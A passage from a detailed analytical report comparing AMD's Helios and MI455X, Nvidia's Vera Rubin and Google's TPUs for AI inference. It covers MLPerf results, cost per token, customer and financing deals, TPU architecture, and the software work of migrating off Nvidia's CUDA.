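AMD's figure is harder to check because AMD measured it in its own laboratory and did not submit it to MLPerf. Peddie advised buyers to compare the numerical precision, system configuration and software versions behind both figures before applying them to real services.

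Both figures also come from the benchmark's offline test, in which all the requests are available from the start and nobody is waiting for an answer, so the operator can use the largest batches the machine will hold. MLPerf has two other tests for this model that limit waiting time, and Nvidia's results show how much those limits can affect throughput. The table gives tokens per second per GPU, calculated from Nvidia's totals. The GB300 NVL72 is Nvidia's previous-generation rack.

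| MLPerf test | Limit on waiting | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | None | 16,435 | 9,393 |
| Server | 2 seconds for the first token, then 80 milliseconds per token | 16,332 | 7,042 |
| Interactive | 1.5 seconds for the first token, then 15 milliseconds per token | 9,066 | 3,612 |

A limit of 15 milliseconds per token means about 67 tokens a second for each user. Meeting it cuts Vera Rubin's output by 45% from its offline level, and the GB300's by 62%. Because the loss varies by machine, AMD's 30% lead in the offline test could grow, shrink or disappear in the interactive one. In July, AMD claimed double-digit gains over Vera Rubin at a range of speeds per user, but Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* noted that AMD had modeled those comparisons.

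It is also unclear why the lead is as large as 30%, when AMD's own comparison showed its chip with only 6% more memory bandwidth and 15% more arithmetic throughput. In November, AMD attributed the result to faster links between GPUs and up to 20% more HBM bandwidth than Vera Rubin. The two bandwidth claims are hard to reconcile, because a 6% advantage implies that Vera Rubin reads about 22 TB a second, while a 20% advantage implies only about 19.4 TB. AMD may have compared its chip with different configurations of Nvidia's. Its chip's larger memory could also have contributed to the 30% lead by allowing bigger batches.

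Another possible explanation is that Nvidia hadn't finished tuning its software. It labels its Vera Rubin results as preview submissions, and its racks have improved a lot after their first results. In September 2025, Nvidia reported 5,842 tokens per second per GPU for the GB300 on the same offline test. By version 6.1, the figure had risen 61% to 9,393 with the same GPU, though in a larger system. A similar improvement would put Vera Rubin ahead of AMD's October result, but AMD will be improving its software too.

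AMD's previous chip, the MI355X, has a better-documented record. MLCommons published version 6.0 of the MLPerf inference benchmark on April 1, 2026. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* warned that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had submitted different models, scenarios and system sizes. AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1, though taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that the company said it intended to in future.

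AMD did submit results for Llama 2 70B, an older and much smaller model from Meta. Digital Terminal's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves Over 1M Tokens/Sec in MLPerf 6.0 AI Benchmark* gave an offline total of 1,042,110 tokens a second on 87 GPUs, or about 11,980 per GPU. In the next round, servers with Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs reached about 12,840 and 14,220 per GPU on the same test, putting the MI355X 7% behind the B200 and 16% behind the B300. These gaps are approximate because the systems and rounds differ, but AMD's previous generation was close behind Nvidia's.

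The research firm SemiAnalysis runs another benchmark, InferenceX, which measures throughput at different speeds per user, and publishes new results as the software changes. In June, AMD (2026) used these results to show that the MI355X had become more than 100 times as fast on DeepSeek V4 in less than a month, on the same hardware. This was a success, as AMD said, but it also means that a customer who ran the model in the first days got less than a hundredth of the speed the chip could reach. For a provider that wants to offer each new model as soon as it comes out, that delay could matter more than a 30% lead months later.

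Nvidia's numbers also change quickly, though less dramatically. The company reported that software improvements alone had cut the cost of running one of OpenAI's open models on the B200 from 11 cents per million tokens to 2 cents within two months. Buyers therefore can't safely base a winter purchase on a benchmark from spring.

### From throughput to cost per token

Throughput matters to a buyer because it determines how many tokens share the cost of the chip:

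cost per million tokens = cost per chip-hour ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

A chip that costs more per hour can produce cheaper tokens. Nvidia gives an example based on InferenceX results from April 2026. A GB300 costs $2.65 an hour and produces 6,000 tokens a second, or 21.6 million an hour, so a million tokens cost about 12 cents. The H200, from an earlier generation, costs $1.41 an hour but produces only 90 tokens a second, so a million tokens cost more than $4. Nvidia chose a case that favors its newer chip, since the test required fast responses, which the H200 handles badly.

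The same formula gives a rough cost for Helios. AMD hasn't published a price, but *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse With MI455X* (Mujtaba, 2026) put a rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. That is $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU, or about $2 to $2.20 an hour over four years of constant use. Each GPU's share of the rack's 245 kilowatts is 3.4, which adds 27 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is $2.25 to $2.45 an hour per GPU. At 21,333 tokens a second, a million tokens would cost about 3 cents.

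Any provider's actual cost per token would be higher, because this estimate leaves out interest, cooling, the building and staff, and assumes the chip runs at its offline speed around the clock. If requests kept the chip busy only half the time, the cost per token would nearly double. The estimate also can't be compared with Nvidia's 12 cents, which comes from a test with a much stricter speed requirement.

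The rack's price makes up almost nine-tenths of the cost in this example. Cutting power use by 30% would save less than 4% per token, while raising throughput by 30% would save 23%. Power matters much more when a data center can't get any more of it, because the operator then wants as many tokens as possible from each megawatt, even if the chips cost more.

In July, AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) claimed that Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than the competition. AMD's own laboratory estimated this figure rather than measuring what customers had paid. If the 30% advantage held up in real use, Nvidia would have to cut Vera Rubin's hourly price by about 23% to match AMD's cost per token.

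AMD claims 30% more tokens and 30% more tokens per dollar. If a chip achieves both against the same rival, the two chips must cost about the same per hour. AMD made the two comparisons separately, so this only tentatively suggests that it is trying to compete on output rather than price. Large customers negotiate their own prices, and the published evidence doesn't show what any of them pay.

### Chips that keep the model next to the circuits

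AMD's advantage in memory matters less if another company's chip takes over decode. Some companies have replaced HBM with SRAM, a much faster type of memory built into the processor. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. Its current version, the WSE-3, has 44 GB of SRAM and can read it at 21,000 TB a second, around 900 times as fast as the MI455X reads its HBM.

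These wafers have limited memory capacity. Eight would be needed to hold the 336 GB of weights in the DeepSeek-R1 example, before storing any caches, while one MI455X can hold them all. Groq used much smaller chips with 230 MB of memory each, and would need almost 1,500 of them. Such machines make sense for customers who will pay extra for very fast answers, but for everyone else, systems with HBM can serve far more users for the same money.

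An operator can combine GPUs with SRAM chips. The GPUs handle prefill, which is limited by arithmetic speed, then pass the cache to the SRAM chips, which generate the answer. AMD and Cerebras announced a partnership on low-latency, high-throughput inference on July 23, 2026, the day AMD launched Helios. The companies are pairing AMD's rack-scale equipment with Cerebras's wafers, according to Shilov (2026) in *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference*.

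Before AMD partnered with Cerebras, Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to license Groq's technology and hired its founder, in a deal reported at $20 billion, so AMD's partnership looks more like catching up than taking a lead. Nvidia and AMD both seem to accept that GPUs with HBM are not the best choice for the fastest answers. If the market for those answers grows, buyers will care less about how quickly AMD's chips can read their HBM and more about how well the different machines work together.

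### Who has agreed to buy AMD's chips

AMD's three largest publicly known customers for these chips are OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. All three agreements predate November 12, so neither AMD's published test nor Huang's resignation can explain them.

| Customer | Announced | Size | Share warrants | For inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | Up to 160 million AMD shares | Not limited to it |
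| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 gigawatts | Up to 160 million AMD shares | Largely, as Meta presented it |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | Undisclosed; $5–10 billion in Morgan's estimate | None announced | Yes |

Companies now measure such deals by the electric power the chips will need, in gigawatts. At 245 kilowatts per rack, one gigawatt could power at most about 4,000 Helios racks, which would cost at least $20 billion at Mujtaba's price. The real number of racks would be lower because cooling and other equipment also need power. By this rough estimate, a six-gigawatt deal could be worth more than $100 billion, but only if the customer buys the full amount over several years. AMD was due to start delivering the first gigawatt to each of OpenAI and Meta in the second half of 2026.

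The warrants let OpenAI and Meta buy AMD shares for a cent each. They take effect in stages, as each customer deploys more chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. For OpenAI, the last target is $600 a share. At that price, its full 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

The shares work like a rebate for the customer, so they belong in the cost per token. A chip that is a slightly worse buy than Nvidia's at list price could be a much better one once the buyer counts the shares. Meta's deal, like OpenAI's, is therefore weak evidence of the chips' quality. Both customers also signed months before AMD launched the MI455X. They could study AMD's plans and test its older chips, but they were largely betting on a product that didn't exist yet.

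Microsoft's agreement is better evidence than OpenAI's of demand for AMD's chips in inference. Morgan described it as a very large deployment of Helios racks, specifically for running leading AI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced no warrants, so it had less reason than OpenAI to accept a worse chip to get a stake in AMD. It signed before any outside test of Helios, but it already had experience with AMD's networking chips and, as a cloud operator, can measure cost per token on its own services.

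The size of Microsoft's order is uncertain. Morgan expected it to cover hundreds of thousands of GPUs and cost $5 billion to $10 billion. At Mujtaba's price per rack, that would buy only about 65,000 to 144,000 GPUs. Either Microsoft got a steep discount or one of the estimates is inaccurate.

AMD also named Anthropic among the companies that described their work with it at the July launch. A joint appearance is much weaker evidence than a purchase agreement. Smaller buyers such as Cirrascale make the list more varied but account for little volume.

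Some of these customers may have chosen AMD partly because they couldn't get enough chips from Nvidia. Morgan wrote in July that both companies had sold every GPU they could make for the rest of 2026. When Nvidia is sold out, buyers will accept a chip that is good enough, so AMD can win orders without being 30% faster.

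## How does Google sell its TPUs to other companies?

For years, other companies could use Google's TPUs only by renting them in Google Cloud, whereas AMD sells its AI chips to any company that can put them in a data center. Google now also places TPUs in customers' own data centers and supplies them to Crux AI, a new cloud company that the investment firm Blackstone controls. Google plans to offer them through Oracle's cloud as well, starting in 2027.

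Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure said in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) that TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. The largest known deals are with Anthropic and Meta. All of Meta's deals are rentals, and as of early December 2026 it had not yet signed its two largest.

### How a TPU multiplies matrices

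A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a grid of thousands of small units, a design that Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* calls a systolic array. Each unit multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a running total and passes its numbers to its neighbors, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory for every multiplication.

Suppose two tokens enter a layer of a model as the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 4). The layer's weights are 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. For the first token, the layer should produce 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 and 1×6 + 2×8 = 22. For the second, it should produce 43 and 50.

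Each unit in a two-by-two grid stores one weight. The first number of each pair enters the top row from the left, and the second enters the bottom row one step later. At each step, a unit multiplies the arriving number by its weight and adds any total from above. It then sends the new total down and the original number to the right.

| Step | Top left (5) | Top right (6) | Bottom left (7) | Bottom right (8) |
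|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | |
| 3 | | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | | | | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

The finished answers, in bold, leave from the bottom of the grid. The calculation's eight multiplications take 16 inputs, but the chip reads only eight numbers from memory. A larger grid saves more reads. When two 256-by-256 matrices go through a grid of the same width, the chip reads each number once and uses it in 256 multiplications.

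The units are idle half the time in this example because the numbers take time to reach the far corner and leave the grid. In a grid 256 units wide, a single token would take 511 steps to pass through, and each unit would work during only one of them. With 10,000 tokens, each unit would be busy 95% of the time. A chip can fill some of the idle time by starting on the next matrix early, but the design still works best for long, regular streams of work such as training and prefill.

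Matrices that don't divide evenly into the grid also waste capacity. A matrix 300 columns wide needs two passes through a 256-column grid, and the second pass uses only 44 columns. Some AI programs, including many recommendation systems, spend much of their time looking up scattered entries in huge tables, which a grid can't speed up. Google gives its training chips a separate processor for those lookups.

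Like TPUs, GPUs contain matrix units and reuse numbers they have already read. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* distinguishes the chips by how they organize work. A GPU assigns tasks to thousands of small cores as it runs, while a TPU relies on a few very large matrix units. This makes the GPU more flexible when the work is irregular.

During decode, a TPU still has to wait for weights from HBM, just as a GPU does.

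### How Google links TPUs into pods

A pod is a group of TPUs with direct high-speed links between them. In the current generation's training system, the TPU 8t, a pod can contain 9,600 chips, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). Nvidia's and AMD's newest racks each link 72 GPUs.

The size of the pod matters because chips that train a model together have to combine their results after every step. In a cluster of GPU racks, the fastest links connect only chips in the same rack, and traffic between racks uses a slower network. In a TPU 8t pod, the fast links connect all 9,600 chips. The pod has about 2,070 TB of HBM, compared with 31 TB in a Helios rack, and its peak four-bit computing speed equals that of 42 Helios racks.

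That is 133 times as many chips for 42 times the arithmetic, so each TPU is much less powerful than AMD's GPU. Its links are also slower. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gave the transfer rate as 19.2 terabits (2.4 TB) a second, while AMD states 3.6 TB a second for each GPU in Helios.

Another drawback is the distance data may have to travel between chips. The TPU 8t pod is a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid in which each row of chips closes into a ring. Each chip links directly only to its neighbors, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the longest trip covers half of each ring, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. This layout is fine for most training, where chips mainly exchange data with their neighbors, but it is slow for models with many experts, where a token may have to go to any chip in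 the pod.

Google therefore connected the chips in its inference system, the TPU 8i, differently. In a layout called Boardfly, four chips share a board, eight boards form a group, and optical switches connect up to 36 groups. No chip is more than seven hops from any other. Gupta and Mugazambi claim this cuts delays by up to 50% for work that needs a lot of communication. The pod has room for 1,152 chips, but at most 1,024 are active at a time, so the rest are presumably spares.

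Most outside customers rent a slice, which is part of a pod and works as one machine. For the largest training runs, Google can connect more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 pods, in one network, and its software can spread a single run over more than a million chips. Hardly any outside customer needs that many.

### The eighth generation

Google introduced the TPU 8t and 8i in April 2026 and added the TPU 8tx and 8i Max on November 9, three days before Huang resigned from Nvidia. The specifications come from Gupta and Mugazambi and from Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Tom's Hardware estimated the 8i Max figures by doubling those of the 8i.

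| System | Main use | Peak four-bit operations a second | HBM | Memory bandwidth | Host processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | Large-scale training | 12.6 quadrillion | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | Google Axion |
| TPU 8i | Inference | 10.1 quadrillion | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | Google Axion |
| TPU 8tx | Confidential inference, small-scale training | Not stated (same silicon as 8t) | Not stated | Not stated | AMD EPYC |
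| TPU 8i Max | Agents with long contexts | About 20.2 quadrillion | Not stated | About 17.2 TB/s | Not stated |

The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM per chip, three times as much as the previous generation, so that it can keep more of each conversation's cache beside the arithmetic units. For DeepSeek-R1, that SRAM would hold the cache for about 5,500 tokens at most, and longer conversations would still need HBM.

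The TPU 8tx is for regulated companies and governments that want to run AI on sensitive data. It offers confidential inference, in which the hardware isolates the data and the model so that even the company operating the machine can't read them. Google used its own Axion processors to manage the 8t and 8i but chose AMD's for the 8tx, so AMD earns money from a system that competes with its own GPUs. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* says the likely reason is that Google's audited security software runs only on x86 processors, the type that AMD and Intel make.

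In mid-November, Google still listed all four systems as "coming soon". The newest TPU generally available to cloud customers was Ironwood, from 2025, which has 192 GB of memory per chip and pods of up to 9,216 chips. Google and its largest customers may already be using eighth-generation chips, but an ordinary company couldn't simply rent one.

Google claims that the 8t delivers up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as Ironwood, and that the 8i delivers up to 80% more inference per dollar. These figures compare TPUs only with older TPUs, so they don't help a buyer decide between Google and Nvidia. Google also did not take part in the April 2026 round of the MLPerf inference benchmark, according to taekim. A company has to test TPUs on its own models to find out whether they are cheaper.

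### Who owns the chips and who takes the risk

AI chips are expensive and lose value quickly, and how a customer gets TPUs determines who bears the loss if the chips sit idle or become outdated.

| Route | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | Who loses most if they sit idle | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google, or a customer with a long contract | Operating |
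| Customer's own data center | The customer, if it buys them | Mainly the customer | The customer | Google says customers can do this |
| Crux AI | Crux | Crux | Blackstone first, then the lenders | Raising loans, with 500 megawatts due in 2027 |
| Oracle's cloud | Presumably Oracle | Oracle | Presumably Oracle | Announced for 2027 |

Google rents TPUs to customers through Google Cloud, and pays for the chips, the building and the power itself. Customers on short contracts can leave if a better chip appears. Committing for several years usually gets a customer a lower price, but it has to keep paying even if it no longer needs the computing.

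Google sells some TPUs for use in customers' own data centers. In November 2025, The Information reported that Google was pitching this arrangement to Meta and to financial institutions. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that by July 2026, Google's executives were describing the beginnings of a commercial hardware business on an earnings call. In November, Vahdat listed on-premises use as the most recent use of TPUs.

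A bank that buys TPUs can keep its data on its own premises, but it bears the risk that the chips will soon be outdated. It also depends on Google for software and replacements. The two newest systems seem to be aimed at such buyers. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026) judged that they suit private data centers better than the cloud. OpenAI's reported plan to buy TPUs might be another purchase of this kind, though it isn't known where OpenAI would install them.

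Google and Oracle announced on October 27, 2026 that Oracle would offer TPUs from 2027 and add more over several years. Oracle would be the first large cloud provider other than Google to offer them. The companies did not disclose the capacity, the price or which TPUs Oracle would get, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026).

### The Blackstone venture

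Crux AI is a neocloud that rents out TPUs instead of Nvidia's GPUs. Blackstone (2026) announced the venture on May 18, promising $5 billion of equity and 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027. Blackstone has the majority stake, and the total investment could reach about $25 billion including debt, according to The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google’s new TPU cloud*. Google has a minority stake and supplies the chips, The Information reported.

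By September, the venture had a name, Crux AI, and a chief executive, former Google executive Benjamin Treynor Sloss. Its head of development, Alan Duong, had run data center infrastructure at Meta, according to ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026).

Ten banks, including Goldman Sachs and Barclays, were preparing to lend Crux $22 billion to buy TPUs. The chips and Crux's customer contracts secure the loan, according to *多家银行向黑石集团与谷歌母公司Alphabet提供220亿美元与芯片相关的贷款*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The banks were also looking for other lenders to share the risk.

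If Crux can't repay the loan, Blackstone and Google lose their investment first, and the banks then have to recover what they can from the chips and customer contracts. The contracts are probably the more valuable security, because used TPUs may be hard to sell. They depend on Google's software, and few companies have experience running them.

The arrangement resembles Nvidia's support for neoclouds, in that a chip supplier has a stake in a company that borrows heavily to buy its chips. But here Blackstone provides the equity, which Nvidia might have supplied itself in a neocloud deal. Google gets data centers it doesn't have to pay for and a buyer for its TPUs.

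Crux's plans have grown since May. In September, Blackstone was seeking several times as many TPUs as it had first planned, according to a source quoted by The Information and cited in 李's *AI算力投资再加码，黑石据称准备大幅提高谷歌TPU采购量*. By December, Crux had asked its banks to raise the loan to $29 billion. If Blackstone put in no more than its original $5 billion, debt would make up 85% of the total, leaving fairly little equity to absorb losses before the lenders were affected.

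Blackstone is also financing TPUs for a single customer. In August, *Ещё $36 млрд на ИИ Anthropic* (Darth Sahara, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Blackstone was discussing a $36 billion debt deal to lease TPUs for Anthropic, after an earlier $35 billion package. Together, the two would be more than twice the size of Crux's enlarged loan. Under such a lease, Anthropic can use the chips without paying for them up front, and the lenders depend on Anthropic being able to pay rent for years.

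### The main customers

| Customer | Date | Deal | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2025 | Supply of TPUs | Up to 1 million chips | Signed |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Debt to finance leased TPUs | $36 billion, after $35 billion | Second package reported as under discussion |
| Meta | April 2026 | Rental through Google Cloud over several years | Billions of dollars | Reported as signed |
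| OpenAI | October 2026 | Purchase of TPUs | Undisclosed | Reported plan |
| Meta | December 2026 | Lease from Crux AI | 375 megawatts, tens of billions of dollars | Under negotiation |
| Meta | December 2026 | Second rental through Google Cloud | Possibly tens of billions of dollars | Under negotiation |

Anthropic is the clearest example of a leading AI lab that depends on TPUs. Google also invests in Anthropic, so their TPU deal is open to the same criticism of circular financing that Nvidia faces.

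Meta's early talks with Google included TPUs for Meta's own data centers, but every deal it has reportedly signed or negotiated since then has been a rental.

Bloomberg reported the December talks, citing unnamed people. *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) said Meta was close to agreeing a five-year lease with Crux and a separate deal with Google Cloud, but the terms could still change. Another summary, 财联社's *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026), linked the five-year term to the Google Cloud deal, so it is unclear which contract would last that long. Meta, Google and Blackstone declined to comment.

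Meta's lease would take three-quarters of the capacity that Crux plans to offer in 2027. This would make Crux much safer for its lenders. At $20 billion, the lowest figure that fits "tens of billions", Meta's rent would equal 80% of the venture's original $25 billion budget, before interest and running costs. But the lease would leave only 125 megawatts for everyone else, although Crux was meant to bring TPUs to more customers.

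Meta may want TPUs partly because it can't get enough computing capacity elsewhere. Faisal pointed to construction delays at US data centers and noted that CoreWeave had sold most of its capacity through 2027. Renting from Crux would give Meta capacity sooner than building a new site. Meta has also considered renting out its own spare capacity, so it might not use all of these chips itself.

Companies outside the AI industry appear as TPU customers mainly in Google's marketing. Google Cloud says that the trading firm Citadel Securities runs its research programs two to four times as fast on Ironwood at 30% lower cost. It also says that Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, trains its models twice as fast on TPUs at no extra cost, and that the video software company Lightricks increased its daily training steps by 40%. Google doesn't say which chips these companies used before, so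 the gains may come partly from replacing old hardware. But the examples show that companies outside the AI industry use TPUs for real work.

### Why a customer might hesitate

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all develop models that compete with Google's Gemini. If they use TPUs, they pay a rival, show it how much computing they need, and rely on it for more as they grow. Oracle competes with Google in cloud computing. Nvidia also backs its customers' competitors, but it doesn't run a leading chatbot or a giant public cloud.

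Google can offer these customers some separation from itself. Crux has its own managers and a different majority owner, a company with TPUs in its own building controls access to them, and the 8tx can hide a customer's data from the operator. But Google still designs the next TPU and decides how many each customer gets. Anthropic and Meta seem to have decided that the extra computing is worth depending on Google.

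A more practical problem is that few clouds offer TPUs. A company that builds its service on Nvidia's GPUs can move to another cloud if its provider raises prices or has an outage, but a TPU customer has had far fewer alternatives. Google is adding Crux and Oracle to address this. *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute'* (Hale, 2026) described Oracle's as the first rival cloud to get TPUs. Both companies are due to start offering them in 2027, so for now most customers have to go to Google.

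Google also needs TPUs for Gemini, Search, Photos and Maps. According to Ghoshal, it still keeps most of the chips for itself. When chips are scarce, an outside customer has to trust Google not to put its own products first. Long contracts help, since Google would have to break them to take the capacity back.

When Google announced the Oracle deal, it argued that demand for AI computing had outgrown any single cloud provider's data centers. Oracle and Crux can address that problem by providing more buildings, power and money, but they can't make more TPUs. Each chip Google sends them leaves it with one fewer to use or rent out itself.

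### Was Nvidia "a generation ahead"?

Nvidia made this claim in a post on November 25, 2025, after the first reports about Meta and a one-day fall of 2.6% in its own shares. It also wrote that it was "delighted by Google's success", continued to supply Google, and had "the only platform that runs every AI model" everywhere computing is done. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia shares drop on report Meta may buy AI chips from Google* (2025) includes the statement.

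Nvidia's claim has held up well on the arithmetic speed of a single chip. SiliconANGLE put Nvidia's best chip at the time, Blackwell Ultra, at 10 quadrillion four-bit operations a second. Google's TPU 8t and 8i, introduced five months later, are about as fast. Nvidia has since moved on to Rubin, which Tom's Hardware listed at 50 quadrillion for inference. AMD's comparison with its own chip implies about 35 quadrillion for Rubin, which is still well above the 20 quadrillion estimated for the TPU 8i Max.

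The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode. The 8i Max should read about 17 TB a second, compared with 22 TB for Rubin. Tom's Hardware concluded that Google was catching up in arithmetic as well. However, the 8i Max puts two TPUs in one package, and Google has given no price or shipping date for it.

A customer doesn't need the fastest chip if slower ones do the same work for less money. Google can link thousands of TPUs, and it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. Meta reportedly signed its first TPU contract less than five months after Nvidia's post and was negotiating for much more by the end of 2026. Nvidia's claim to run everywhere is still harder for Google to match, since TPUs won't reach Oracle's cloud until 2027.

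Google still buys from Nvidia too. In April, Google Cloud announced the TPU 8t and 8i along with machines for rent that use Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, and heise online counted Google among the first customers for that system. A company that rents from Google can therefore use TPUs for some of its work and keep the rest on Nvidia's chips.

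## What must a company change to move off Nvidia's chips?

A company that runs a popular open model can often move it to AMD's chips by installing a different version of the same serving software. Moving to Google's TPUs takes more work. For either chip, the company must translate or rewrite any code it wrote specifically for Nvidia's hardware. Making the model fast enough to justify the move is usually a bigger job than getting it to run. It can take specialists hundreds of hours, so moving makes more sense for companies that spend a lot on chips.

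A company that moves off Nvidia's chips would also be leaving CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which includes a language for writing GPU programs, a compiler, and libraries for common jobs such as multiplying matrices. AMD's ROCm has the same kinds of components, and its language, HIP, closely resembles CUDA. Google's compiler, XLA, instead takes a description of a whole calculation and turns it into a program that runs on a TPU.

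### One service, layer by layer

Suppose a company runs a customer-support assistant on Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using rented Nvidia GPUs.

| Layer | Its job | Moving to AMD | Moving to TPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Sends prompts and uses the answers | No rewriting, but retest the answers | Same |
| Serving software | Queues and batches requests, manages caches | Install the ROCm version | Install the TPU version |
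| Framework | Describes the model as a series of operations | Code usually runs as it is | Change the device name, sometimes more |
| Compiler | Turns the operations into chip instructions | Recompile | Recompile with XLA, which prefers inputs of fixed size |
| Kernels | Small programs that do the heaviest work on the chip | Translate custom CUDA kernels, then retune them | Rewrite custom kernels |
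| Links between chips | Combine results from several chips | Same commands, different library | XLA builds the communication into the program |
| Monitoring | Tracks speed, errors and faults | Replace tools that read Nvidia's hardware | Same |

The application is the easiest layer to move because it exchanges text with the serving software in the same format whichever chip runs the model. The answers may differ slightly, since chips round numbers differently and a tiny difference can change which token the model outputs, so the company should repeat its quality tests.

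vLLM is the most widely used open-source serving software, and SGLang is its main rival. vLLM aims to release a new version every two weeks, with ready-made packages for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, according to Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*. In July, its nightly tests ran on two Nvidia chips and two AMD chips. The release packages did not include one for TPUs, which have a separate version.

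Software updates can cause problems on Nvidia's chips too. In May, a new version of vLLM broke one of OpenAI's open models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and sharply slowed a DeepSeek model on another Nvidia system. Luu noted that a slowdown rarely causes a crash, so users still get answers but wait longer. A company that has moved therefore needs to compare the new system's speed and accuracy with the old one's, which is a good reason to run both for a while.

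### Moving to AMD

Most open models use the PyTorch framework. AMD made PyTorch programs easy to move by reusing Nvidia's names. In vLLM's code, an AMD GPU has the device type "cuda", and the library that connects AMD's chips has the same name as Nvidia's, "nccl". A program that specifies a "cuda" device can therefore run on an AMD chip without edits.

Custom kernels are harder to move. A CUDA kernel specifies how to divide work among thousands of threads, where to keep the data, and when threads must wait for each other. *Kaizen* (2026), a study of translating scientific programs, described converting kernels by hand as laborious and error-prone. HIP's commands are similar to CUDA's, so much of the conversion is mechanical, but Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-center GPUs use groups of 64. For this reason, vLLM doesn't support bitsandbytes, a library for compressing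 models, on those AMD chips.

A company running a standard model can usually rely on kernels that others have written, but these don't support every model equally well. In a vLLM forum post, *ROCm/vLLM issues compared to CUDA/vLLM*, one developer described trying two models on a rented AMD MI300X. A version of Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters ran, but vLLM had no tuned settings for five of its matrix sizes. The developer estimated that the missing settings reduced speed by 10% to 25%, and that tuning would take 30 to 40 hours on one GPU. An Nvidia model, Nemotron 3 Super, loaded completely and then failed because AMD's library didn't support one of its operations.

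The post is one person's experience, and Anthropic's Claude wrote much of it. The developer later withdrew a claim that AMD users had no tuning tool. But both problems are the kind a company should look for in a trial.

Choosing the wrong kernels can reduce throughput by far more than 25%. vLLM's *Beyond Porting* compared seven ways of computing attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, on AMD's chips. The versions built on AMD's own kernels had 1.2 to 4.4 times the throughput of the alternatives.

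Older measurements also show AMD's chips running well below their advertised speed. The MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations a second in a test cited by *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), less than half the advertised 1,307 trillion. The review attributed the gap to immature software. In October 2025, *HipKittens* (2025) measured only 259 trillion on the newer MI355X when PyTorch's standard attention code was calculating how to adjust the parameters during training. AMD has since released several versions of its ROCm software, so neither figure is a good guide to current performance.

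Developers can avoid writing each kernel twice by using Triton, a language that compiles for both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. In *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025), Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues at IBM redesigned and tuned a generic attention kernel, raising its speed from 19.7% to 105.9% of that of the best available one. Portable code can therefore be fast, but it can be very slow until experts work on it.

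### Moving to TPUs

TPUs traditionally worked best with JAX, Google's framework, while most outside customers use PyTorch. Google has tried several ways to run PyTorch models on TPUs. vLLM's first TPU version used an early link between PyTorch and XLA, and its second translated PyTorch models into JAX. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* says Google's newest system, TorchTPU, will replace the translation layer. A company that built its service on the second version may therefore have to migrate again.

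Google developed TorchTPU with Meta and released it as open source in October 2026. It lets a developer run the same PyTorch model on Google's TPU chips by changing "cuda" to "tpu". *TorchTPU* (Basile, Voznesensky and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4,821 of 4,917 popular models ran without crashing. In a smaller set chosen to cover different designs, 638 of 657 gave results close to a GPU's. The support assistant would need a stricter test, because a language model passed this one if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was within 10% of the comparison figure, which is a fairly loose standard.

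XLA has traditionally needed to know the size of every input in advance, so when requests vary in length, the service must either pad short inputs or recompile the model for each new size, which is very slow. Google is adding support for inputs of any length up to a set maximum, but hasn't yet turned it on by default.

XLA builds communication between chips into the compiled program, so TPUs running slightly different programs can get stuck waiting for each other or corrupt memory. TorchTPU prevents this by compiling each exchange separately, which can make the whole job 30% to 40% slower. Developers can recover the speed by marking code as identical on every chip, but the failures can return if it isn't.

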